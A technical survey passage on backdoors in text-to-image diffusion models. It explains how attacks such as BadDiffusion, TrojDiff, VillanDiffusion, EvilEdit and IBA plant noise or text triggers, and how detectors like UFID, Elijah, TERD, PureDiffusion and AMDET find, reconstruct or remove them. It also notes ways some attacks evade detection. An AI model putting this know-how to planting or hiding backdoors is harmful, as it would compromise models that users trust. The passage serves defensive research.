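TNC-Detect checks the first 30 steps of a 50-step run and flags a prompt if any step exceeds its boundary. It can stop at the first violation but must check all 30 steps before passing a prompt. It also identifies the steps at which the anomaly appeared, and Wang and colleagues use these steps to repair the model.

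They compared TNC-Detect with NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | TNC-Detect AUROC (%) | TNC-Detect accuracy (%) | NaviT2I AUROC (%) | NaviT2I accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 100.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| BadT2I (invisible character) | 96.7 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 91.4 |
| BadT2I (sentence) | 95.8 | 91.2 | 85.8 | 74.5 |
| Personalization | 81.3 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 52.7 |
| EvilEdit | 80.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 63.4 |

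The largest gains were on the sentence trigger and on Personalization. TNC-Detect does not examine individual words, so the number of words in the trigger should not affect it.

NaviT2I's AUROC of 65.8% on Personalization is far below the 99.8% in its own test, but the two tests used different attacks under the same name. Zhai and colleagues used Textual Inversion, while Wang and colleagues used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model on a few pictures. The DreamBooth backdoor barely changed the noise in the early steps and changed it more in later ones, so a detector that stops after one step would miss most of the evidence. NDDL's best results also came from the middle of the run.

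The scores on EvilEdit and Personalization may overstate how well both detectors work. Every triggered prompt for these attacks mentioned a dog or a dog toy, but the benign prompts for EvilEdit mentioned no dogs, and Wang and colleagues built the Personalization test the same way. Some of the measured difference between triggered and benign prompts could therefore come from the mention of dogs rather than from the backdoor.

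Changing the sampler or the number of denoising steps (from 20 to 500) hardly affected TNC-Detect. Backdoors were harder to detect in larger models. On Stable Diffusion XL, TNC-Detect had an average AUROC of 82.5% over four attacks, compared with 76.3% for NaviT2I, but only 65.3% on EvilEdit. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise, so Wang and colleagues measured the change in the latent instead. TNC-Detect then had AUROCs of 83.0% and 92.1% on the two BadT2I triggers, while NaviT2I was no better than guessing. In its own test on the related Stable Diffusion 3.5, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9% on Rickrolling, so its failure may be specific to BadT2I or to Stable Diffusion 3.

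TNC-Detect depends on the guidance scale, which sets how strictly the image follows the text. A higher scale changes the size of the predicted noise for every prompt, with or without a trigger. When Wang and colleagues generated images at other scales but kept a baseline made at 7.5, detection became much worse, and it recovered when they used a baseline made at the matching scale. An auditor therefore needs to know the scale of each logged run and have a baseline made at that scale.

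A more basic limit is that the method would probably miss backdoors in the text encoder. All five attacks in the test alter how the U-Net removes noise. Wang and colleagues didn't test Rickrolling or IBA, which alter the text encoder and leave the U-Net unchanged. Under these attacks, the U-Net should generate the target image as steadily as it would from an ordinary prompt for that image, so the auditor should find no spike.

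### UFID: comparing the images themselves

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a detector that needs only prompts and finished images. It adds a random, unrelated phrase to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates a new image. By default it does this four times, giving five images including the original. The images should differ if the prompt is ordinary, but all look much the same if it contains a trigger that forces one fixed image.

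To measure the similarity, UFID passes each image through CLIP's image encoder and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings. Guan and colleagues describe the result as a graph in which each image is a node and each pair's similarity is the weight of the edge between them. The graph's density is

DS = Σ_{m<n} S_mn / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of images and S_mn is the similarity of images m and n. Because the sum counts each pair once and N(N − 1) counts it twice, the density is half the average similarity, and its maximum is 0.5.

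The following example uses three images and invented similarities. Image A comes from the original prompt, B from the prompt with "Iron Man" added, and C from the prompt with "Kitchen Dish Washer" added.

| Prompt | A and B | A and C | B and C | Sum | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: "a photo of a dog sleeping" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0.250 |
| VillanDiffusion trigger, one fixed picture | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 2.91 | 0.485 |
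| EvilEdit trigger, dog becomes zebra | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.53 | 0.255 |

With a threshold of 0.35, UFID would flag only the VillanDiffusion prompt. The EvilEdit images show a zebra alone, a zebra with Iron Man and a zebra with a dishwasher. They differ from one another about as much as images of the same scenes with a dog do, so their density is almost the same as the benign prompt's. A threshold low enough to catch EvilEdit prompts would also flag many ordinary ones.

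Guan and colleagues support the method with a proof that clean outputs vary more than backdoored ones after a small disturbance. The proof covers Gaussian noise added to the starting noise, not phrases added to a prompt. It also assumes that clean outputs vary more by a fixed margin before the disturbance, which is most of what the proof is meant to show. The evidence that the method works on text triggers therefore comes from experiments.

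UFID sets its threshold from 20 different clean prompts. It generates an image for each, computes each image's average similarity to the other 19, and takes the highest average. This value must be halved to be comparable with the density as printed. The score, however, comes from variants of one prompt, which naturally share a subject, so a benign prompt with a dominant subject could exceed the threshold.

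Three groups have measured UFID's performance. Guan and colleagues used models fine-tuned on Pokémon captions, and Zhai and colleagues used MS-COCO captions. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IBA, reports the share of triggered prompts that UFID caught.

| Attack | AUROC, Guan and colleagues (%) | AUROC, Zhai and colleagues (%) | Share caught, Zhang and colleagues (%) |
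|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 94 | 95.7–99.9 | 86.3 |
| Rickrolling | 91 | 72.9 | 64.3 |
| Rickrolling (style version) | 87 | 69.1 | – |
| Personalization | 81 | 64.0 | – |
| BadT2I | – | 47.6–62.4 | 40.5 |
| EvilEdit | – | 42.7 | 4.0 |
| IBA | – | – | 0.8 |

In all three tests, UFID works best on VillanDiffusion, which always produces the same picture. Rickrolling replaces the prompt with a fixed description, which the model can draw in more than one way, so its images probably vary more. UFID is weak or useless on attacks that change one object or a patch. It also flagged 15.4% of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues ran on an unmodified model, so the 4% it flagged on EvilEdit is well below its apparent false-alarm rate.

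Guan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their test on BadT2I's object version, the densities of triggered and clean prompts were hardly distinguishable. They therefore added a second score, which uses CLIP to measure how poorly the image matches the prompt. If a prompt asks for a motorbike and the model returns a bicycle, the match should be poor. The defender still needs only the prompt and the image. With the second score added, AUROC was 94% on the object version, 90% on the patch version and 86% on the style version. Each test used only 100 prompts, written by ChatGPT. The second score could also cause new false alarms, because image generators often misdraw complicated prompts even without a backdoor.

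IBA defeats UFID in another way. IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, which changes when UFID adds a phrase to the prompt to make its variants. Only the original prompt still contains the trigger, so four of UFID's five images are ordinary pictures that differ from one another. IBA's training makes this more likely because it includes prompts with words added, deleted or reordered as examples of benign input.

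### Changing the prompt so that the trigger does not fire

If a small change to the prompt can switch a backdoor off, a service could make such changes to every prompt and never need to identify the triggered ones. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tested this defence before most of the detectors existed. Their software alters the prompt before it reaches the text encoder, using some combination of four changes:

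- It replaces look-alike characters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble.
- It replaces words with synonyms.
- It translates some words into another language, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato".
- It deletes, swaps or inserts characters at random, so that "beautiful car" becomes "beautful car".

The encoder can still interpret most of these altered words, but the attacker trained the backdoor on the exact trigger. Chew and colleagues illustrated this by plotting the encoder's embeddings before and after a Textual Inversion attack. Before the attack, the trigger "beautiful car" was close to variants such as "beautiful automobile". The attack moved the trigger next to "chow chow", the dog breed it targeted, but did not move the variants with it. Replacing the trigger with a variant therefore roughly restores the user's intended meaning.

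The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero for two Rickrolling triggers and two Textual Inversion triggers. For VillanDiffusion, it fell from 99% to 28% with the trigger "latte coffee" and from 100% to 30% with "mignneko". FID, the usual measure of image quality, improved on benign captions in every case, for example falling from 41.4 to 31.3 on the Rickrolling models. But FID would not detect a realistic image that doesn't match its caption.

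These results also depended on knowing the attack. Chew and colleagues chose different changes and strengths for different attacks, and even for the two VillanDiffusion triggers. They altered half the words against Rickrolling and limited how much each word's meaning could change, but altered every word against "latte coffee", with no limit on meaning. A defender who does not know which backdoor a model contains would need one setting that works for all of them, and Chew and colleagues left finding one to future work.

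Zhang and colleagues later judged the defence impractical because it strongly degraded images from benign prompts. It also worked less well on IBA, which still succeeded on 35% of triggered prompts, compared with 28% for VillanDiffusion and none for Rickrolling. IBA's trigger is the order of nouns and verbs in the prompt. Synonyms and misspellings usually leave that order unchanged, which probably explains why IBA kept working here, whereas the phrases UFID adds disabled it.

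Even when the defence works and the service returns a harmless picture, the operator does not learn that an attack took place or that the model contains a backdoor. Another trigger or a less thorough alteration could still activate the backdoor.

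## Reconstructing a trigger hidden in the starting noise

A defender who reconstructs the trigger, instead of only disrupting it, learns that the model contains a backdoor and often what the backdoor makes the model generate. The defender can also use the trigger to repair the model. Researchers have made the most progress with noise triggers, which are easier to search for than words.

Their methods address three attacks from 2023. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff attack models that take no prompt. The unconditional form of VillanDiffusion, which is from the same group as BadDiffusion, extends BadDiffusion to more kinds of model and more samplers. In all three, the attacker controls the training. The trigger, δ, has the same dimensions as the noise. It may be a grey box in one area or a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole grid.

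### How the attack shifts the noise

Ordinary training turns an image into noise centred on zero, and the model learns to reverse this process. The attacker adds a second process that turns the target image, y, into noise centred on the trigger, δ. The model learns to reverse that as well, so it generates y when it starts from noise centred on δ.

| Process | Noised image at step t | Noise at the last step |
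|---|---|---|
| Benign | √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε | ε |
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t · y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · δ | ε + δ |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t · y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · γε + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (1 − γ)δ | γε + (1 − γ)δ |
| VillanDiffusion | a_t · y + b_t · ε + c_t · δ | Noise centred on δ |

In TrojDiff, γ sets how much noise the attacker blends with the trigger. In VillanDiffusion, a_t, b_t and c_t depend on the model type, and c_t rises from zero to one. With BadDiffusion and a common 1,000-step schedule, the target has a weight of 0.28 and the trigger 0.72 at step 500. By step 1,000, the target's weight falls to 0.006.

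A single forward step of BadDiffusion shows where the attack leaves a trace:

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) · ε + (1 − √α_t) · δ

Here α_t is the factor for that step alone, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors up to step t. To reverse the step, generation has to remove a little of δ as well as some noise. But apart from adding fresh noise, the sampler can only subtract a multiple of what the network predicts:

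x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + fresh noise

The network's prediction must therefore contain part of the trigger. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, matched the trigger terms in the two processes and concluded that this part is λ_t δ, where

λ_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

On their schedule, λ_t is about 0.16 at step 100, 0.48 at step 500 and 0.50 at step 1,000. The formula contains neither the trigger nor the target, and at step 1,000, where generation starts, the target also has almost no weight in the input. A defender can therefore look for the trace at that step without knowing what the backdoor generates.

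### Finding a one-pixel trigger

Suppose an image has only one pixel and the trigger is δ = 8. On clean noise, the network should return its input, because at the last step the input is all noise. On triggered noise, it should return the noise plus half the trigger. An input of 8.3 contains noise of 0.3, so the prediction should be 0.3 + 4 = 4.3. The network therefore subtracts 4 from inputs near the trigger and returns inputs near zero unchanged. Suppose it switches between these two behaviors at an input of 4.

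The defender does not know that δ is 8, but can test a candidate τ by adding it to random noise and averaging the predictions. For τ = 10 and noise values of −1.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the predictions are 4.8, 6.3, 6.4 and 6.5, which average 6. If 10 were the trigger, the average would be half of it, 5, so the gap is 1. With a step size of one, each step of gradient descent on the squared gap lowers τ by the gap.

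| Update | Backdoored model: candidate | Average prediction | Gap | Clean model: candidate | Average prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The search approaches 8 on the backdoored model and zero on the clean one. But a search that started at 1 on the backdoored model would also end near zero, because inputs around 1 do not activate the backdoor. A result near zero can therefore mean either that the model is clean or that the search never came close enough to the trigger. Such failures are harder to rule out with real images, which have thousands of values to adjust.

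### Searching at the first denoising step

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, introduced the first defence based on this trace. It minimises

L(τ) = ‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

where E is the average over random noise and T is the step at which generation starts. This is the gap from the one-pixel example, measured over the whole grid. The method needs the model's weights but no images.

An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 after trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models. Truong and Le's formula later explained why this works for BadDiffusion. A value of 0.5 fits TrojDiff less well because TrojDiff trains the network to predict only the noise. The attacker removes the trigger by switching to a modified sampler, so the true scale is zero.

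Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, avoided having to choose a scale. They feed the model two inputs that contain the same candidate trigger but different noise, ε₁ and ε₂, and minimise

L(τ) = ‖[ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂]‖ − κ‖τ‖

If τ is the real trigger, both brackets contain the same multiple of it, which cancels in the subtraction whatever its size. In the one-pixel example, both brackets equal 4. The last term, with a small weight κ, favors larger candidates so that the search does not settle on zero.

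Mo and colleagues derive the first term as a lower bound on the attacker's training loss. A trigger the model has learned perfectly brings the bound to zero, but other patterns could too. For example, the one-pixel clean model gives a difference of zero for every candidate. TERD therefore relies on real clean networks responding inconsistently to noise that is not centred on zero. Mo and colleagues report that on clean models the search ends near zero.

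TERD searches for the trigger in two stages. The first uses only steps in the noisiest 1% of the process, where the target hardly affects the input, and replaces the target with random noise. Mo and colleagues prove that the difference this substitution makes never grows as more noise is added. The second stage generates an image from the candidate trigger in ten steps, then refines the candidate using that image as the target. The recovered trigger was at a distance of 21.9 from the true one with the first stage alone, 23.6 with the second alone and 18.3 with both.

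These distances are square roots of the summed squared errors over the 3,072 values of a small colour image. A distance of 18.3 corresponds to a typical error of 0.33 per value, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise.

### Following the trigger over several steps

PureDiffusion uses the trace at more than one step. It picks a random step t, runs generation from the start down to that step and minimises

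L(τ) = E‖ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε), t) − λ_t τ‖²

Gradient descent works back through every step of the run, which takes a lot of memory, so Truong and Le used only the first ten steps. They raised this to 50 in an extended version, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*.

They present estimating λ_t at every step as their main advance over Elijah. But their formula for BadDiffusion gives 0.50 throughout the first 50 steps, the same as Elijah's. The improvement over Elijah on that attack more likely comes from requiring the trace to persist from step to step.

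A defender who does not know the noise schedule can estimate the scales by planting a trigger of their own, δ̂, in a copy of the suspect model. They then run the copy with that trigger and compute

λ_t = ε_θ(x_t, t) · δ̂ / ‖δ̂‖²

For a single pixel, the scale is the average prediction divided by the planted trigger, so a trigger of 6 and an average prediction of 3 give a scale of 0.5. Truong and Le's argument that the result also applies to the attacker's trigger holds only within one attack method, because other methods have different formulas. The defender therefore has to guess which method the attacker used. The extension is meant for defenders who cannot see the model's parameters, but planting a trigger and running gradient descent through the network would normally require access to them.

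The extension also gives a nonzero formula for TrojDiff, where Mo and colleagues give zero. TrojDiff's training objective uses the plain noise as its target, which supports Mo and colleagues.

After the multi-step search, the extended method refines the trigger with a second loss that compares two noise samples, much as TERD does. The first loss is better at finding a pattern that activates the backdoor, while the second is better at finding one that resembles the original trigger.

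| Loss | ASR of recovered trigger (%) | Distance to true trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 92.8 | 29.8 |
| Two-sample | 72.9 | 19.3 |
| Both in sequence | 93.1 | 18.3 |

A recovered trigger can work without being an exact copy. In tests of the original PureDiffusion, a planted warning-sign trigger produced the target picture of a cat in 62.5% of attempts. The version PureDiffusion recovered produced it in 100%, although that version was slightly further from the planted trigger than Elijah's. An attacker could use the same search to strengthen a backdoor. All the success rates in that paper are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 images.

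### Searching for noise that makes images alike

A defender can also search for the trigger by its effect on the finished images. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) looks for a pattern that makes images generated from different noise resemble one another. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the first part of the loss is one minus the average cosine similarity of the vectors.

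This alone would often find the wrong pattern, because clean models also produce near-identical images from some patterns, usually a flat colour or meaningless noise. Jiang and colleagues assume that an attacker wants a recognisable picture, so they add a penalty for images whose entropy is below 0.1 or above 8.5. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are, so it is very low for a black square and very high for random noise. Without the penalty, detection accuracy fell from between 97% and 100% to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack.

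Diff-Cleanse does not depend on how the network's prediction shifts, so it needs no scale. It assumes that the triggered images are alike. That assumption can hold even when the target is a class of pictures, such as horses, because the encoder gives similar vectors to pictures of the same kind of object.

### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

Every search returns some pattern, even on a clean model, so the defender needs to test whether the pattern is a real trigger. An and colleagues generate 16 images with the recovered trigger and calculate the average distance between pairs. A backdoored model should produce the same target each time, so the distance should be small. They also measure how noisy the images are, because a clean model usually produces noisy images when given a false trigger. They then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell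 clean models from backdoored ones using these two numbers. This requires models backdoored by some other attack. A defender who has only clean models can set a threshold on either number instead.

Diff-Cleanse applies a fixed rule. It flags the model if at least half the images form a group with cosine similarities above 0.9.

Mo and colleagues object that TrojDiff can have many different target images, which would make such tests unreliable. They examine the recovered trigger itself. For each value τ_i in the grid, they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far noise centred on τ_i is from ordinary noise. If the two have the same spread, it is

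d_i = τ_i²/2

TERD takes the mean and variance of these numbers over the grid. On a grid of four values, a trigger of (1, 1, 1, 1), which covers the whole grid, gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of zero. A patch of (2, 0, 0, 0) also gives a mean of 0.5, but its variance is 0.75. A clean model, whose recovered pattern is near zero, should have a low mean and a low variance. When only clean models are available for reference, TERD flags a model if either statistic is more than three standard deviations above its average over those models.

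The extension of PureDiffusion combines both approaches. It flags a model if the recovered trigger makes the images at least five times as similar as usual (the image test) or if the trigger's KL divergence is too high (the trigger test). The combination helps because the tests fail on different attacks. When each backdoor had three targets, the image test was 66.1% accurate and the trigger test 97.7%. When triggers were made to resemble ordinary noise, the image test was 97.1% accurate and the trigger test 46.7%. Together they were about 98% accurate in both cases.

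### What the experiments found

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, using 32 × 32 pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and larger pictures of celebrities' faces. The random forest was 98% to 100% accurate on every attack. With only clean models for reference, accuracy was 92% to 100%. Elijah also detected every model in a test where the triggers were white squares from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels.

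Other groups could not reproduce these results. In Mo and colleagues' tests, Elijah flagged 52% of BadDiffusion models. It flagged every TrojDiff model but also every clean model in that test. The random forest may be part of the problem, since Mo and colleagues appear to have trained it on backdoors with a single trigger and target. Jiang and colleagues measured 62% accuracy for Elijah on a group of VillanDiffusion models on which An and colleagues had reported 100%. Jiang and colleagues also measured 50% accuracy on latent diffusion models, the closest in design to Stable Diffusion, and the triggers Elijah recovered there never produced the target.

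TERD made no errors in its own tests, which covered small and large images, trigger sizes from 4 × 4 to 14 × 14 pixels, and models with as little as 2% of their training data poisoned. The triggers it reconstructed were also closer to the true ones than Elijah's were, with distances of 20.7 versus 32.9 for BadDiffusion, 4.3 versus 22.6 for TrojDiff, and 30.0 versus 43.0 for VillanDiffusion.

The extension of PureDiffusion then compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. Some of the backdoored models had the attacks' default triggers, such as a box or a small stop sign. Others had triggers that Truong and Le chose because they were harder to recover, such as warning signs and a stop sign 18 pixels wide. The table gives the share of backdoored models each method detected.

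| Attack | Triggers | Elijah (%) | TERD (%) | Extended PureDiffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 89.1 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25.0 | 11.7 | 92.6 |
| TrojDiff | Default | 43.2 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 15.9 | 65.5 | 98.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 11.5 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8.2 | 5.8 | 76.2 |

TERD raised few false alarms except on VillanDiffusion with difficult triggers, where it flagged 14% of clean models. It failed mainly because its search did not find the trigger. When the trigger was the large stop sign in a BadDiffusion-type model, the triggers recovered by Elijah and TERD never produced the target, while PureDiffusion's did so 69% of the time. As in the one-pixel example, a search that ends in the wrong place makes a backdoored model look clean.

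The comparison probably favours PureDiffusion, since its developers chose the difficult triggers to challenge the earlier methods. Even so, it shows that methods with perfect scores on boxes and small signs can do worse on other patterns. The defender does not know which pattern the attacker chose, so a clean result from any of these methods is weaker evidence than a detection.

Jiang and colleagues tested Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Its detection accuracy was at least 97% for every group. The recovered triggers produced the target in 83% to 100% of attempts when the target was a single image, and in 71% to 73% when it was a class of images. The comparison in the extension did not include Diff-Cleanse, so its performance on the difficult triggers is unknown.

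All these searches take little time compared with training a model. On an A100 graphics card, TERD took 11 to 24 minutes per small-image model, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train one. The extended PureDiffusion took about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090, though this figure probably leaves out the time to plant a surrogate trigger.

### Repairing the model

With a recovered trigger, the defender can repair the model instead of discarding it. An and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the backdoored model and retrain the original to give the same predictions on triggered noise as the copy gives on clean noise:

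L = ‖ε_θ(ε + τ) − ε_frozen(ε)‖ + ‖ε_θ(ε) − ε_frozen(ε)‖ + ordinary training loss

The second term keeps the model's behaviour on clean noise unchanged. With only the first two terms, 20 updates were enough to disable the original trigger, but another search found a different trigger that still produced the target. Adding ordinary training solved this. For that training, the defender can use either a tenth of the original training images or images that the backdoored model generated from clean noise, and the two worked equally well.

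After the repair, the attack success rate fell by 96% to 100%, and FID rose by only 3% on average. Ordinary training without the recovered trigger left the backdoor almost fully effective.

Jiang and colleagues instead remove the channels of the network that matter more for triggered noise than for clean noise, then retrain briefly. Removing 1% to 2% of the channels was enough. A method that chose channels without using the trigger had to remove 7% to 13%, which harmed image quality more. Even recovered triggers that rarely produced the target were good enough to identify the right channels.

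### Checking the noise itself

A recovered trigger also allows input-level detection. TERD compares how probable the starting noise is under two distributions, one centred on zero and one on the recovered trigger, and rejects the noise if the second is more likely. When both distributions have the same spread, this means checking which centre is closer to the noise. An inaccurate recovered trigger can therefore still work, provided it is closer to the true trigger than zero is. The check takes under 0.003 seconds, and TERD made no errors on 50,000 samples.

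In *DisDet*, Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) showed that a defender can check the noise without reconstructing the trigger. Their detector makes a histogram of the values in the noise and computes its KL divergence from a histogram of ordinary Gaussian noise. It rejects the input if the divergence is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean samples. The detector caught every trigger from the earlier attacks they tested. But a histogram doesn't record where the values are, so an attacker can design a trigger that leaves it almost unchanged.

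Both checks matter only if the service lets someone else supply the noise.

### Why a clean result does not rule out a text trigger

A text trigger leaves the starting noise centred on zero, so a model with only a text backdoor has no shift for these searches to find. The correct result is a pattern of zeros, the same as for a clean model. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion could therefore work correctly and still pass a model that contains Rickrolling, EvilEdit or any of the other text attacks.

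*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, separates the two problems by assigning Elijah to attacks on models without prompts and T2IShield to text-to-image attacks. It uses TERD only for poisoned noise.

Mo and colleagues exclude text triggers because, they say, purifying the text encoder or inspecting the model by hand can easily defend against them. This does not hold for EvilEdit, which leaves the text encoder unchanged. A noise trigger poses little risk to someone who downloads a text-to-image model and samples the noise themselves, so the backdoor most likely to affect them is one that these methods cannot find.

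## Finding a text trigger and removing its effect

People who download a text-to-image model have its weights but rarely a prompt that contains the trigger, so they have to search through words to find it. The gradient descent that recovers noise triggers does not work directly on words, and a defender who does not know the backdoor's target may not recognise it when the model produces it.

### Why gradient descent does not lead to a word

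The text encoder starts by replacing each token with a fixed vector from a table. A defender can calculate how the output would change if one of these vectors moved slightly, but the new vector will almost never match any token's vector in the table.

Suppose each token's vector had only two numbers, with "cup" at (1, 0), "milk" at (2, 3) and the trigger "latte" at (4, 2). A search that starts from "cup" might stop at (2.6, 2.4) because the model already responds there as it does to "latte". The nearest token to that point is the harmless "milk". The defender has found a vector that activates the backdoor, but cannot type it into a prompt and would wrongly guess that "milk" is the trigger.

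The search also needs a way to recognise a trigger. If the defender knew the target, they could score each candidate by how closely the generated image resembled it. Without the target, they can look for a word that makes all images alike, which would work for Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion. But EvilEdit's "tq dog" produces an ordinary picture of a zebra in whatever setting the prompt describes. The defender would have to compare the image with the prompt to notice the error, and the search would have to try "tq" in front of "dog" to produce it.

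### The cost of trying every token

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens. If generating an image takes 3.18 seconds, one image for every token takes

49,408 × 3.18 s ≈ 157,000 s ≈ 44 hours

A company might accept this for a single check. But one image for every ordered pair of tokens takes

49,408² × 3.18 s ≈ 7.8 billion s ≈ 246 years

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Assimilation Matters* that a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ triggers of length k, and that the defender does not know k. BadT2I's trigger "I like this photo." has five tokens if the full stop counts as one.

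The 44-hour figure is also optimistic. At the 14 seconds per image measured for T2IShield on an older graphics card, the single-token search would take eight days. Generating one image per token would miss any trigger that affects only one kind of object, unless the test prompt named that object. Trying each token with 80 common objects would increase the search time from 44 hours to about 145 days.

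The search is much faster if the backdoor is in the text encoder, because the defender can compare the encoder's output with a clean copy's without generating images. At an assumed 1,000 prompts per second, testing all single tokens would take under a minute and testing all pairs about 28 days. Testing all longer triggers would still take too long.

### Recovering a vector from the text encoder

AMDET, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Assimilation Matters*, is the closest method to trigger inversion for text. It searches for a vector that activates the backdoor but does not try to turn that vector into words. It inserts a vector v just after the beginning marker in 4,000 ordinary prompts, then changes v by gradient descent until the encoder behaves as if the prompts contained a trigger.

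AMDET recognises that behaviour without knowing the target by relying on a version of assimilation inside the encoder. Wang and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the output embeddings of a prompt's tokens, which was typically around 0.8 for triggered prompts and lower for benign ones. They link this to self-attention, through which tokens affect one another's embeddings. Most of the attention goes to the beginning token in a clean encoder but to the trigger in a backdoored one. During backdoor training, attention moved to the trigger at almost the same time as the embeddings became more alike.

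The search minimises

L(v) = L_assimilation + λ · L_deviation + γ · L_anchor

where λ and γ are weights. The first term falls as the embeddings within each prompt become more alike. The second is the similarity between the encoder's output with v and without it, so it falls as v changes the meaning of the prompt. The third compares the suspect encoder with a trusted one, called the anchor, on the same altered prompts. It falls as the two encoders disagree, since a backdoor should affect only the suspect one.

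Even a clean encoder can contain a vector that behaves like a trigger. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP and loaded the result into Stable Diffusion, the model generated nearly identical images regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call this a natural backdoor feature.

To judge whether v comes from a planted backdoor, AMDET examines how the loss changes around it. It calculates the loss on a two-dimensional grid of small displacements from v and estimates the curvature at each point. If three neighbouring points have losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, the curvature is 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is positive, as at the bottom of a bowl. Losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 give −0.2, as on a ridge. The loss around v formed a smooth bowl in backdoored encoders and an irregular surface in clean ones.

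AMDET reports a backdoor if three conditions hold:

- The embeddings have an average similarity above 0.8 in at least 99% of test prompts.
- The outputs with and without v have a negative cosine similarity in at least 95% of them.
- At least 80% of the curvature values are positive.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean fine-tuned models, built from CLIP and two related encoders, LongCLIP and SigLIP. The triggers had between one and fifteen tokens. The average F1 was 89.9%, and a scan took about 336 seconds on an RTX 4090. On CLIP, AMDET detected about 91% of the backdoored encoders but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 13% of the clean ones. On SigLIP, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. The false-alarm rate on CLIP may be higher than 13%, because precision was only 75.7% at the same thresholds in the tests used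 to compare settings.

Without the anchor, AMDET detected no backdoors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's public CLIP encoder, so a trusted copy is easy to get. But a user with that copy could remove a Rickrolling backdoor without any search by replacing the suspect encoder with it. AMDET is more useful when the suspect encoder has fine-tuning that the user wants to keep.

The recovered vector can reveal the target. On CLIP, its output was 86% to 88% similar to the real trigger's output, and images generated from it showed much the same content. On SigLIP, the similarity was only about 50%.

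AMDET covers only text-encoder backdoors with a fixed trigger that imposes the same target on any prompt. It cannot find EvilEdit or VillanDiffusion, which leave the encoder unchanged. IBA alters the encoder, but its trigger is an arrangement of ordinary words, which one inserted vector is unlikely to reproduce.

### Looking for traces in the weights

STEDF, the detector that came closest to NDDL's accuracy in NDDL's own test, looks for signs left by planting the backdoor. Pan and colleagues found that planting a backdoor makes gradients accumulate abnormally, which they call enrichment, and that only some denoising steps matter for it. STEDF combines the pattern that enrichment leaves in the weights with differences between denoising steps.

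Li and colleagues describe STEDF as a way to distinguish malicious models from benign ones, but they evaluated it on benign and triggered prompts. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how well STEDF would classify a model that hasn't yet received a triggered prompt. Pan and colleagues present STEDF as a detector, and it does not identify the trigger.

No published method recovers an arbitrary text trigger from a suspect text-to-image model alone, so a defender who needs to know the trigger has to wait until someone uses it in a prompt.

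### Splitting a flagged prompt

When a detector flags a prompt, the search for the trigger narrows from the whole vocabulary to the few words in that prompt. T2IShield, by Wang and colleagues, uses a binary search. It generates an image from the first half of the prompt and uses CLIP to compare it with the image from the full prompt. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it keeps that half. Otherwise it tries the second half. It repeats this until one token remains.

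The table shows the search for the VillanDiffusion trigger "latte" in the prompt "a man with latte sitting near the beach". It treats each word as one token. The similarity values are invented, but the threshold of 0.85 is the published one.

| Text used | Similarity to the original image | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "a man with latte" | 0.97 | Keep this half |
| "a man" | 0.41 | Try the other half |
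| "with latte" | 0.96 | Keep this half |
| "with" | 0.38 | Try the other half |
| "latte" | 0.97 | Report as the trigger |

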